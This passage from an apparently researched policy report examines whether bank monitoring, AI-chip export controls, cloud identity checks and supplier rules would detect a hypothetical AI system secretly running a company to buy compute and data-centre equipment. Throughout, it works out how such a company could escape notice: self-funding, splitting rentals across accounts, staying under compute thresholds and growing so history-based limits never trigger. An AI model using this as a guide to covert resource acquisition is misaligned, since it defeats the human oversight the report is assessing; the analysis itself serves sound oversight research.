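Defenders of the system answer that a report can be useful without starting a case. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them, which exposes them in other ways. Splitting up deposits, for example, gives the bank a reason to file a SAR, and financial institutions reported more than 900,000 such instances a year between 2019 and 2023. This deterrent works on people with cash to hide, so it has little effect on a company that pays lawful bills by wire. An AI system trying to avoid SARs might still buy more slowly, but no statistic would record that effect.

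Old reports also help investigators reconstruct what a suspect did. The 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards drew on 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. Agencies presumably nominate their best cases, so the average is not typical, but it shows how much investigators can gather once they have a name. If a bank reported the example company in the company's first year and nobody read the report, an agent could still use it years later to find the company's early suppliers and accounts.

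The federal register of company owners would be less help. GAO (2026) found that searches of it by the six agencies in a pilot programme fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption of American companies, which made up about 99 percent of those originally covered. Three of the six agencies left the pilot.

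### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

All of this assumes that the bank's software examines the payments. According to the Department of Justice, the automated system at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, failed to monitor 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024. The unmonitored transactions numbered 14.6 billion and were worth $18.3 trillion.

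The gap began earlier, in about 2011, when the bank started excluding all domestic ACH payments, most cheques and transfers between its own accounts from monitoring. Employees proposed monitoring ACH payments in 2012, 2019 and 2020, without success. Senior executives expected each department to keep its budget flat, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, and it removed at least nine.

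The example company pays its contractors through ACH, which TD's software did not monitor. The software did monitor some wire transfers, but it had no scenario for detecting a change in a customer's own behaviour. It also applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a one-person business. If a software firm's spending had risen from $1 million to $100 million a year, it might have triggered a scenario for large wires, but no scenario would have flagged the increase itself.

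One group of TD's customers moved sums on the example company's scale. The group said it worked in sales finance and property, with annual sales of no more than $1 million and wire transfers of no more than $25,000. It then moved over $1 billion through the bank, most of it over nine months in 2023 and 2024, and more than 90 percent of the incoming money came from a cryptocurrency exchange. FinCEN found that TD did not report the group until after the bank had received several inquiries from law enforcement. The group had moved more than a thousand times its stated annual sales, a much larger mismatch than the example company's bank would see.

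Bank staff did notice some customers. Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through TD, brought so much cash into its branches that one store manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Internal reports on cash and bank cheques repeatedly singled out companies in his network. The executive responsible for compliance was the only person who received these reports, but she said she had not read them carefully because she assumed others were getting them too. The bank's investigators also told branch staff to stop sending referrals about some of the people involved for six months, because those people were already under investigation. Some staff concluded that the activity must be acceptable. According to the inspector general of the federal deposit insurer (FDIC OIG), one employee accepted gift cards worth over $11,000 and left Sze's name off a report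 that should have identified him.

The bank's monitoring did not expose any of this. FinCEN states that its investigation did not result from disclosures by the bank. TD filed many of its SARs only after agents pursuing launderers asked about particular customers. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) lists IRS criminal investigators, the deposit insurer's inspector general and the Drug Enforcement Administration as the investigating agencies. Bank examiners had criticised TD's monitoring since 2013, but managers did not tell them how much it left out. In August 2023 senior managers learned the extent of the gap from a comparison with new software. They presented the findings to executives at least four times over the next six months, but the bank began to act only when a regulator found out.

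So the discovery depended on crimes already under investigation, mainly drug trafficking and money laundering. A detective following stolen or drug money would not arrive at the example company's bank. If that bank had a gap like TD's, investigators could discover it through other customers, but they would then have no particular reason to look at the example company. A review of old payments might reach it. FinCEN required TD to pay for such a review. It also imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty and counted about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank had failed to report.

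TD was also an unusually bad case. FinCEN found that it spent an order of magnitude less on these checks than its peers, so most large banks presumably do better. TD's experience also suggests that a better scenario would help. When it finally introduced one that looked for changes in customers' behaviour, this led to a SAR in April 2024 on a customer whose suspicious activity had begun four years earlier. But broader coverage produces more alerts for analysts to review, and TD estimated that its new system would require almost three times the staff.

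### Pooling data across banks

A single bank sees only its own side of a payment. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows American banks to share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but only about 65,000 SARs, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. Banks could rarely use the provision to share information about the example company, since a bank that only wondered who was running it would not be trying to identify either crime.

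*Project Aurora* (2023), run by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, tested what wider data sharing could achieve. It used artificial payment data with money-laundering schemes planted in it, and compared banks that each applied rules to their own data with systems that analysed networks of accounts across banks and countries. The pooled systems detected up to three times as many complex schemes and produced up to 80 percent fewer false positives. Those are best-case results, and they can't be attributed to pooling alone because the systems also used different analytical methods.

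*Project Hertha* (2025), which the Hub ran with the Bank of England, tested the more modest idea that the operator of a payment system could add to the banks' own checks using only limited data about each payment. In a simulation with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, the operator's analysis helped find 12 percent more illicit accounts. The improvement was 26 percent for patterns of crime that the participants had not seen before. Hertha's result is probably the better guide because it measures what the analysis adds to the checks banks already do.

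Both experiments used synthetic customers, so their designers decided what crime looked like and how unusual honest customers could be. Real businesses behave in unusual ways that nobody thinks to simulate, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice. The planted accounts also represented criminals moving illicit money, not an AI system buying transformers.

Pooling data would help most if the buyer had spread its spending over a hundred companies, because common suppliers or transfers between the companies might connect them. It would add less if the buyer used a single company with one account, because the bank already sees every payment. Even then, pooled data could provide a comparison group of large buyers, which a single bank lacks.

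### What changed in 2026

The rules on which transactions banks must report stayed the same, but FinCEN proposed to change how it judges banks. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities as FinCEN Releases FY 2025* (2026) summarises a rule proposed on 7 April, which would separate a bank's duty to set up a monitoring programme from its duty to run it properly. Regulators would generally act on failures of the second duty only if they were "significant or systemic".

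TD's failures would surely still qualify, but a bank that overlooked one peculiar software company would have less reason to fear a penalty. If excessive penalties push banks into reporting everything, as Takáts's model predicts, the proposal should reduce the number of pointless reports and make the remaining ones easier to use. However, any report on the example company would most likely be precautionary too.

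FinCEN has separately proposed paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. This could bring another case like TD's to light sooner. A contractor who discovered that an AI system was running the example company would be paid only if the discovery led to a penalty under the laws the programme covers.

The IRS is trying to improve suspicious activity reports (SARs). Through its CI-FIRST program, IRS investigators tell banks which information helps them most. Banks that follow this advice should write more useful SARs about tax fraud and money laundering. The advice will not teach them to recognize an AI-directed company, because the investigators have never prosecuted one.

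### Which of the example company's payments would look suspicious

Very few of the company's payments would look suspicious on their own. The ratings in the table are for a bank that monitors all its payments and compares customers with their own past behaviour. They are judgements rather than test results.

| Payment | Would software flag it? | Would an analyst report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server rental and a few contractors, at $1 million a year | Unlikely | No |
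| Pay for several hundred contractors | Perhaps, when the number first jumps | Unlikely |
| A wire of $40 million for land | Likely | Unlikely, if there is a contract and a plausible project |
| Deposits for transformers from a foreign manufacturer | Perhaps, depending on the country | Unlikely |
| A large incoming payment that nobody can explain | Likely | Likely |
| Spending of $10 billion a year | Almost certain | Only if the funding or ownership makes no sense |

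Incoming money is more likely to raise suspicion than outgoing money, because banks mainly look for the proceeds of crime. If the company pays for its land out of several years of software sales, its account records show where the money came from, but if $100 million arrives from an investor whom the manager can't describe, the analyst has good grounds for filing a SAR even though the land purchase is ordinary.

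The manager may struggle to answer if the analyst asks why the company needs three times as much capacity as its sales seem to justify, or who decided to build in that county. But she is checking whether the payment makes sense for the business, and once she has the contract and the planning documents, she has little reason to ask more.

A bank with good monitoring would therefore probably flag the company at least once as it grew from $1 million to $100 million, and might file a report naming the company and its manager. Since nobody has accused the company of anything, an official would be most likely to open the report after searching for the manager's name in an unrelated investigation, such as one into his own taxes.

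## Export controls on AI chips and identity checks on cloud customers

Unlike a bank, a company that sells AI chips or rents out compute knows what the buyer gets. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted who may receive the most powerful chips, but Chinese buyers have kept getting them through intermediaries. These purchases are the closest thing to a natural experiment on large-scale hidden buying. The intermediaries concealed their customers and spent billions of dollars on chips that officials, journalists and the manufacturer were all watching.

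### How export screening works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American system. It first restricted advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts, and tightened the rules a year later. A company that wants to export a server containing AI chips goes through these steps:

1. Classification: it finds the entry on the government's control list that matches the server's technical features. For advanced chips and the computers built around them, the main entries are 3A090 and 4A090.
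2. Licence requirement: it checks whether that entry needs a licence for this sale. The location of the buyer's headquarters matters as well as the delivery address. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
3. Barred parties: it compares the names in the order with government lists of people and firms that may not receive the goods.
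4. Warning signs: it looks for anything odd, such as a buyer who will not say what the servers are for or whose business has no use for them.
5. Checks after delivery: officials may visit the buyer and ask to see the goods. The foreign government has to allow this. If it refuses, the United States can tighten restrictions on companies there, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

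Much of this depends on knowing who owns the buyer, and exporters usually get that information from the buyer. In 2025 BIS extended some of its lists to affiliates of the listed companies, which would have made exporters check ownership more closely. It soon suspended the change for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is extended (BIS, 2025). With or without the change, exporters would be looking for a listed owner, and the example company doesn't have one.

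The largest gap is sales inside the United States, as GAO showed by buying military and dual-use equipment undercover. None of these five steps applies to servers that are delivered to Ohio and stay there.

BIS also has few staff to make visits abroad. Around 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed in other countries, only one of whom covered South-East Asia. The two largest known cases of chip diversion ran through that region.

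### How many chips reached China

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found limited smuggling and warned that it could grow, which it did. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including compute rented abroad, which would lower the smuggled share to about a quarter.

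Other estimates are fairly close. For 2024, CNAS (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a median of around 140,000 smuggled chips, and Epoch AI gives 169,000. For 2025, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 216,000 and Epoch AI 280,000. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

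Epoch AI made two calculations and blended them. One starts from publicly alleged cases:

total smuggled = credible quantity in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this figure because most of the allegations have not been proved and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the discounted figure by a detection rate with a median of about 25 percent, which gives a median total of 530,000. This implies a discounted figure of about 130,000. With that figure, a detection rate of 10 percent would give a total of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent about 165,000.

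The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 reporters for two newspapers counted more than 70 distributors and nearly 100 shops. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The blended estimate has a narrower range than either calculation alone, which would be justified if their errors were unrelated. The errors are probably related, because both calculations rely on press investigations and include some of the same chips. The detection rate is the most relevant number for judging how well the checks work, but Epoch AI assumed it rather than measuring it, influenced by studies of tax evasion (25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

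Trade statistics can suggest that export controls are being evaded even when no one has been caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade rarely match exactly, but careless record-keeping is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. This comparison requires both governments to record goods crossing a border, so it cannot be used for servers delivered from one American state to another.

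According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. Nearly all the Blackwells shipped within about a year, so 3 million is a low estimate of one year's output. Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 would then be at most about 9 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

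An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 1,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years together is 466,000 chips, which would draw between 330 and 470 megawatts. Servers, networks and cooling could nearly double that, bringing the total close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power use on that scale is easy to notice, but it exposes a buyer only if someone objects to what the power is for. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese grid operator has no reason to report the chips. An Ohio utility would also have no reason to report the example company.

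### What exposed the largest cases

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, accuses a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker of directing a company in South-East Asia to buy servers that were really for China. Prosecutors allege that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent.

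The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, about three months after those shipments, and Commerce officials later did their own inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants set out to deceive both. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. The buying began sometime in 2024, and the charges came 15 to 27 months later. The announcement credits an investigation by the FBI and Commerce but doesn't explain what started it.

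The indictment states that the company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was ordering, a mismatch that anyone who compared the order with the customer could have noticed. The example company would not show this mismatch, because it has a building and runs its servers there.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may turn out to be a larger case. In three years it went from an inactive gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN reporting summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Its growth did not look suspicious at the time. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes the company as "just the type of fast-growing tech start-up" that Singapore wants to attract.

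*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) traces the Megaspeed case from 2024, when American officials noticed "suspicious activity". Singapore opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. In May American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia's sales therefore ended between five and eighteen months after the first suspicion. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. In December prosecutors charged the head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

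Estimates of how many of Megaspeed's chips are missing differ. Epoch AI's April report relied on Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, while Nvidia's staff had counted about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* gave higher figures of $7.5 billion of imports and 240,000 chips moved to China. The two accounts also disagree about which models went missing, so they may be counting different chips. If the higher figure is right, Megaspeed alone diverted more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, which total about 157,000.

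Most other prosecutions are far smaller. In a case involving the company Hao Global, which led to a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. They would be worth about $44 million at the $25,000 per chip implied by other cases on Epoch AI's list. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in which three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company for shipment through Thailand.

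Outsiders have also found chips by starting with the buyers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data and identified universities and research institutes among the likely recipients of restricted Nvidia chips. This worked because public bodies leave procurement records, whereas an AI system that owns its own servers doesn't have to publish tenders.

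All of these cases were discovered, so they leave out the most successful smugglers and can't show how long the average smuggler goes undetected. Supermicro's and Megaspeed's buyers account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, which may mean that big buyers do most of the smuggling or that small buyers are rarely caught.

Even so, the record suggests that the size of a purchase alone does not expose a buyer quickly. Two little-known companies each bought billions of dollars' worth of closely watched AI chips, from or through a supplier that was well placed to know its large customers. In both cases, it took a year or more for charges to follow. Officials were also looking for this offence, and the chips had to leave their declared location. Neither fact would help expose the example company, which commits no offence by buying chips and would still have all its servers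 in place if an inspector counted them.

### Chip location and remote access in December 2026

Export controls do not track a chip after it leaves the seller. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to confirm where advanced chips are after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft: facility inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips.

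For the last option, a server at a known location could send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. This can show that a chip meant to be in Kuala Lumpur isn't in Beijing, but it can't identify the building.

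The American chip industry's trade association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. A congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia's conduct suggests he is right. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

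The bill is not yet law. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the wider package was still urging the Senate to act a few days later. The bill would cover chips shipped abroad. Applying the same technique to chips in the United States would only confirm the already known location of the example company's servers, in Ohio.

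Remote access is further along. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent controlled chips in a data centre outside China, subject to sanctions lists and some restrictions on use. BIS (2026) presented a new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it has worked since it took effect on 19 November:

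- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or $19 million worth at $25,000 each.
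- Data centres linked into one system count together, so a provider can't treat each building separately.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high.

The last of these restrictions has an exception for buyers with headquarters in the United States, though the exporter must report the sale. The example company is registered in an American state and has no known foreign parent, so if it built in Malaysia, it would probably qualify for this exception, which was intended for American cloud companies. The exporter's report would at least give the government the company's name, the number of chips and an address.

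The new rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out where their customers come from, but no reason to check whether a human runs them.

### Identity checks on people who rent compute

Egan and Heim (2023) had already proposed broader checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their scheme, the government would require cloud companies to identify customers who use enough compute to train a leading model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, the best-known models of the time, and reviewing it regularly. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of customers.

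The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's data. It bills by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into a total number of operations. The scheme would work like this:

1. The provider adds up each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
2. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and asks what the compute is for.
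3. It goes on watching for use that does not fit the stated purpose.
4. It reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government.
5. If a customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider cuts off access.

The GPT-4 threshold is far above what the example company uses in its first year. Analysts usually estimate that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The company's whole first-year budget of $1 million would rent 500,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of the threshold. With $100 million it could cross the threshold several times over, but by then it is buying its own servers. Egan and Heim thought the scheme might later extend to companies' in-house compute, but left this out of the basic design. They also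 left out inference, the running of finished models, which is probably most of what a software company would rent chips for.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim considered a case close to AI-directed acquisition, in which an AI system spreads like a computer worm and tries to obtain more compute. They wanted measures to ensure that only legitimate legal entities get compute. Such measures would stop a program that opens accounts under invented names, but not the example company, which is a legitimate legal entity. LoPucki argued that an algorithm could control such an entity.

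Two other parts of the proposal are more promising. It lists as a sign of high risk that the source of a customer's funding "is not clear", and the provider could demand an explanation or withdraw access. Like a bank's questions about incoming money, this would expose an unexplained backer but not a company that supports itself by selling software. Egan and Heim also pointed out that so few customers need this much compute that a government team could investigate them itself and make spot checks. This would produce fewer false alarms than most tests for a hidden buyer, because the comparison group might contain only a few dozen companies. But the investigators would have to ask who decides what the company does, and Egan and Heim's list of questions covers only owners, directors and senior managers. They also relied on the federal register of company owners, which no longer covers American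 companies.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and their beneficial owners, however little compute they bought, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal did not cover domestic customers. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's order could be used to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department was to set the technical threshold for that reporting duty.

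The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump issued the first, on identity checks, in January 2021. President Biden issued the second, which called for the reports on training runs, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, which suggests that the department does not already require such reports.

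As of December 2026, American cloud companies have no general duty to verify their American customers' identities. Even the 2024 proposal would have required little of the example company once its cloud provider was satisfied that the company and its owners were American.

A few duties are in force elsewhere, but they have other targets. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS allowed some chips into China case by case if the company receiving them ran "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. That condition now matters little because Nvidia has stopped selling those chips. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. This duty falls on the developer, not the cloud company, so an AI system training its own successor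 on rented chips in Frankfurt would itself be responsible for reporting it.

### Why compute may be the easiest purchase to watch

Compute still has advantages for monitoring that no other purchase in this scenario shares. One company, Nvidia, supplies most advanced chips. The chips are expensive enough for a seller to track each one, and they use a lot of electricity. The next table shows what the example company could buy if it spent its entire budget on chips. It assumes $31,000 per chip, roughly the price implied by the Supermicro case, and 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

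| Spending | Chips | Compared with 3 million Blackwells | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 32 | 0.001% | 50–65 kilowatts |
| $100 million | about 3,200 | 0.1% | 5–6.5 megawatts |
| $10 billion | about 320,000 | 11% | 480–640 megawatts |

At $1 million, the company resembles thousands of small firms and university departments. At $10 billion, it would be one of Nvidia's most important customers, and Nvidia's managers would want to meet whoever runs it. The company in the middle row is harder to judge. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. A company with 3,200 chips would need less than 10 megawatts.

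Large orders tend to bring buyers into contact with the seller's staff. One Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to a broker quoted by Epoch AI. Egan and Heim expect anyone spending tens of millions of dollars on cloud compute to negotiate with a sales team. Those conversations give the seller a better chance to notice that an AI is directing the purchase than a name on a form does, but a salesperson has little incentive to question a $100 million order.

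Resale makes Nvidia less effective as a checkpoint, because a buyer can get chips from a dealer, a bankrupt start-up or a cloud company replacing old stock. This trade can become large even under a ban. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips was sold in China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so $100 million would buy between 1,600 and 2,100 chips instead of 3,200. In the United States, the example company does not need to pay this premium, because it can buy openly. Resale matters there mainly because a rule requiring Nvidia to identify its customers would miss everyone who bought second-hand.

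Location checks on newly exported chips would not cover chips that have already shipped, unless Nvidia could add the function through software. By October 2025, 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells had shipped. Nvidia also made an estimated 148,000 A100s, the model before the H100, in the first quarter of 2022 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, which treats about three A100s as equal to one H100. A100s use nearly twice as much electricity as H100s for the same work, so they are a poor choice for a large data centre but usable in a small one.

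A buyer could stay below thresholds by renting chips in small amounts. The 14 million chip-hours in the GPT-4 example equal about 1,600 H100s running for a year. Divided among 100 accounts, that is 16 chips each, which no provider would find unusual. But training a large model normally requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which scattered rentals can't easily provide. Such rentals are much better suited to running many copies of a finished model, the use that Egan and Heim left out. To detect split orders, they propose that providers share information about customers, as banks are allowed to, but they warn that American competition law might hinder this.

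Falling compute needs may be the most serious of these objections in the long run. Egan and Heim accepted that better algorithms could make their threshold too high and wanted the government to keep adjusting it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year (an invented rate), then after three years a model as capable as GPT-4 would need 1.75 million chip-hours instead of 14 million and cost $3.5 million. The example company could afford that soon after its first year. To keep catching such buyers, the government would have to lower the threshold eightfold in three years, and each reduction would bring in more ordinary customers for investigators to rule out. If Karnofsky is right that a modest amount of hardware could house a large population of AI systems, the threshold needed to catch them may already be too low for anyone to investigate every customer above it.

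## What suppliers must notice about orders and supply chains

Besides chips, the example company has to buy steel, motors, transformers and cooling parts for its data centre, and hire people who can install them. The firms that sell these goods follow many supply-chain rules, but most of the rules concern where goods come from rather than who buys them.

### Checks on sellers

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), one of the broadest of these laws, requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, those of their subsidiaries and those of business partners in their "chains of activities". This chain includes a company's suppliers, but on the customer side it includes only firms that distribute, transport or store products on the company's behalf. A steelmaker would therefore have to ask about the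 mine that sells it ore and the haulier that delivers its beams, but not about the company that buys the beams. Similarly, a bank would not have to examine the businesses it lends to.

European lawmakers cut the directive back before it applied to any company. It would originally have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a net turnover above €450 million. The law firm Eubelius gives the new thresholds as 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* gives the threshold for non-EU companies as €1.5 billion of turnover within the EU. The changes entered into force in March 2026. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

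The cuts do not change what a supplier would ask the example company, because even the original directive did not require suppliers to check their customers. But the example company also sells software, and one of its customers may be large enough for the directive to apply. That customer might send the company a questionnaire about working conditions and pollution, which the manager could answer truthfully.

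Officials also check supply chains for forced labour. American law has barred imports made with forced labour since 1930. Since June 2022, customs officers have had to presume that anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang involved forced labour, unless the importer proves otherwise. If the example company imported transformers, officers could hold the shipment and ask for papers tracing the metal back to the smelter. They would read the company's documents, but their aim would be to find out who made the goods. The EU will apply a similar ban from December 2027.

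### Explosives precursors

A few laws require sellers to watch their buyers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers explosives precursors, chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be used to make bombs. A seller must report a transaction within 24 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer wants the chemical for bomb-making, for instance because the buyer cannot explain its intended use. The duty extends to online marketplaces, and each country must set up a contact point to receive the reports, as a European Parliament summary explains. In most countries this is a police unit.

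When a business buys one of the restricted chemicals, the seller must also ask who represents the business, what trade it is in and what it will use the chemical for. Sellers of industrial goods rarely have to ask such direct questions. Even if the same rule applied to transformers, the example company would truthfully name its manager and say that it makes software and is building a data centre, so the seller would have nothing to report.

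It is hard to say how well the regulation works. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the contact points but doesn't give the number of reports they receive. In 2020 the Commission set up a programme to collect such data, and in 2025 it was evaluating the regulation.

### The American opioid record

Sales of opioid painkillers in the United States provide much better evidence. Three distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, buy most of these pills from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

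A distributor must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and must tell the DEA when it finds one. Under the regulation, an order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or far from the normal pattern. In 2007 the DEA made clear that distributors must not ship such orders.

The DEA also records the sales themselves. Manufacturers and distributors report more than 72 million transactions a year to its ARCOS database, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Usefulness of Data on Suspicious Opioid Orders* (2020). No authority keeps a similar record of steel or transformer sales.

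Congressional investigators used ARCOS to study West Virginia, the state with the highest rate of overdose deaths. The table's figures come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), except the state's population, which comes from PBS's *Drug distributors missed suspicious opioid sales to West Virginia, lawmakers say*.

| Destination | Residents | Opioid pills | Period | Pills per resident per year |
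|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacy in Kermit | 406 | nearly 9 million | 2 years | about 11,000 |
| Pharmacies in Williamson | about 3,000 | 20.8 million | 10 years | about 700 |
| West Virginia | 1.8 million | 780 million | 2007–12 | about 72 |

The figures for the two towns overstate what the residents took, because people drove in from elsewhere. A comparison with other pharmacies is fairer. The Kermit pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1, received about 13 million pills between 2006 and 2012. Four Rite Aid branches in the same area received between 1.5 and 2.7 million each over eleven years. Sav-Rite was therefore buying eight to fourteen times as many pills a year as an ordinary pharmacy nearby. In 2006 it ranked 22nd in the country for hydrocodone, one of the two main opioids, so a list of the largest buyers would have exposed it.

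### From a large order to a report

Distributors gave each pharmacy a monthly limit, and their software held any order that exceeded it for an employee to review. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025) describes how they set the limits:

- AmerisourceBergen took the pharmacy's average month over the previous four months and multiplied it by three.
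- Cardinal took the average for pharmacies of similar size and multiplied it by four.
- McKesson multiplied the pharmacy's own past purchases by a certain factor.

A limit based on a customer's own history rises as the customer grows. Under AmerisourceBergen's formula, a buyer whose orders doubled steadily every year would never reach its limit, and the example company grows at about that rate. Cardinal's method is better in principle because one customer's growth hardly changes the average for its group.

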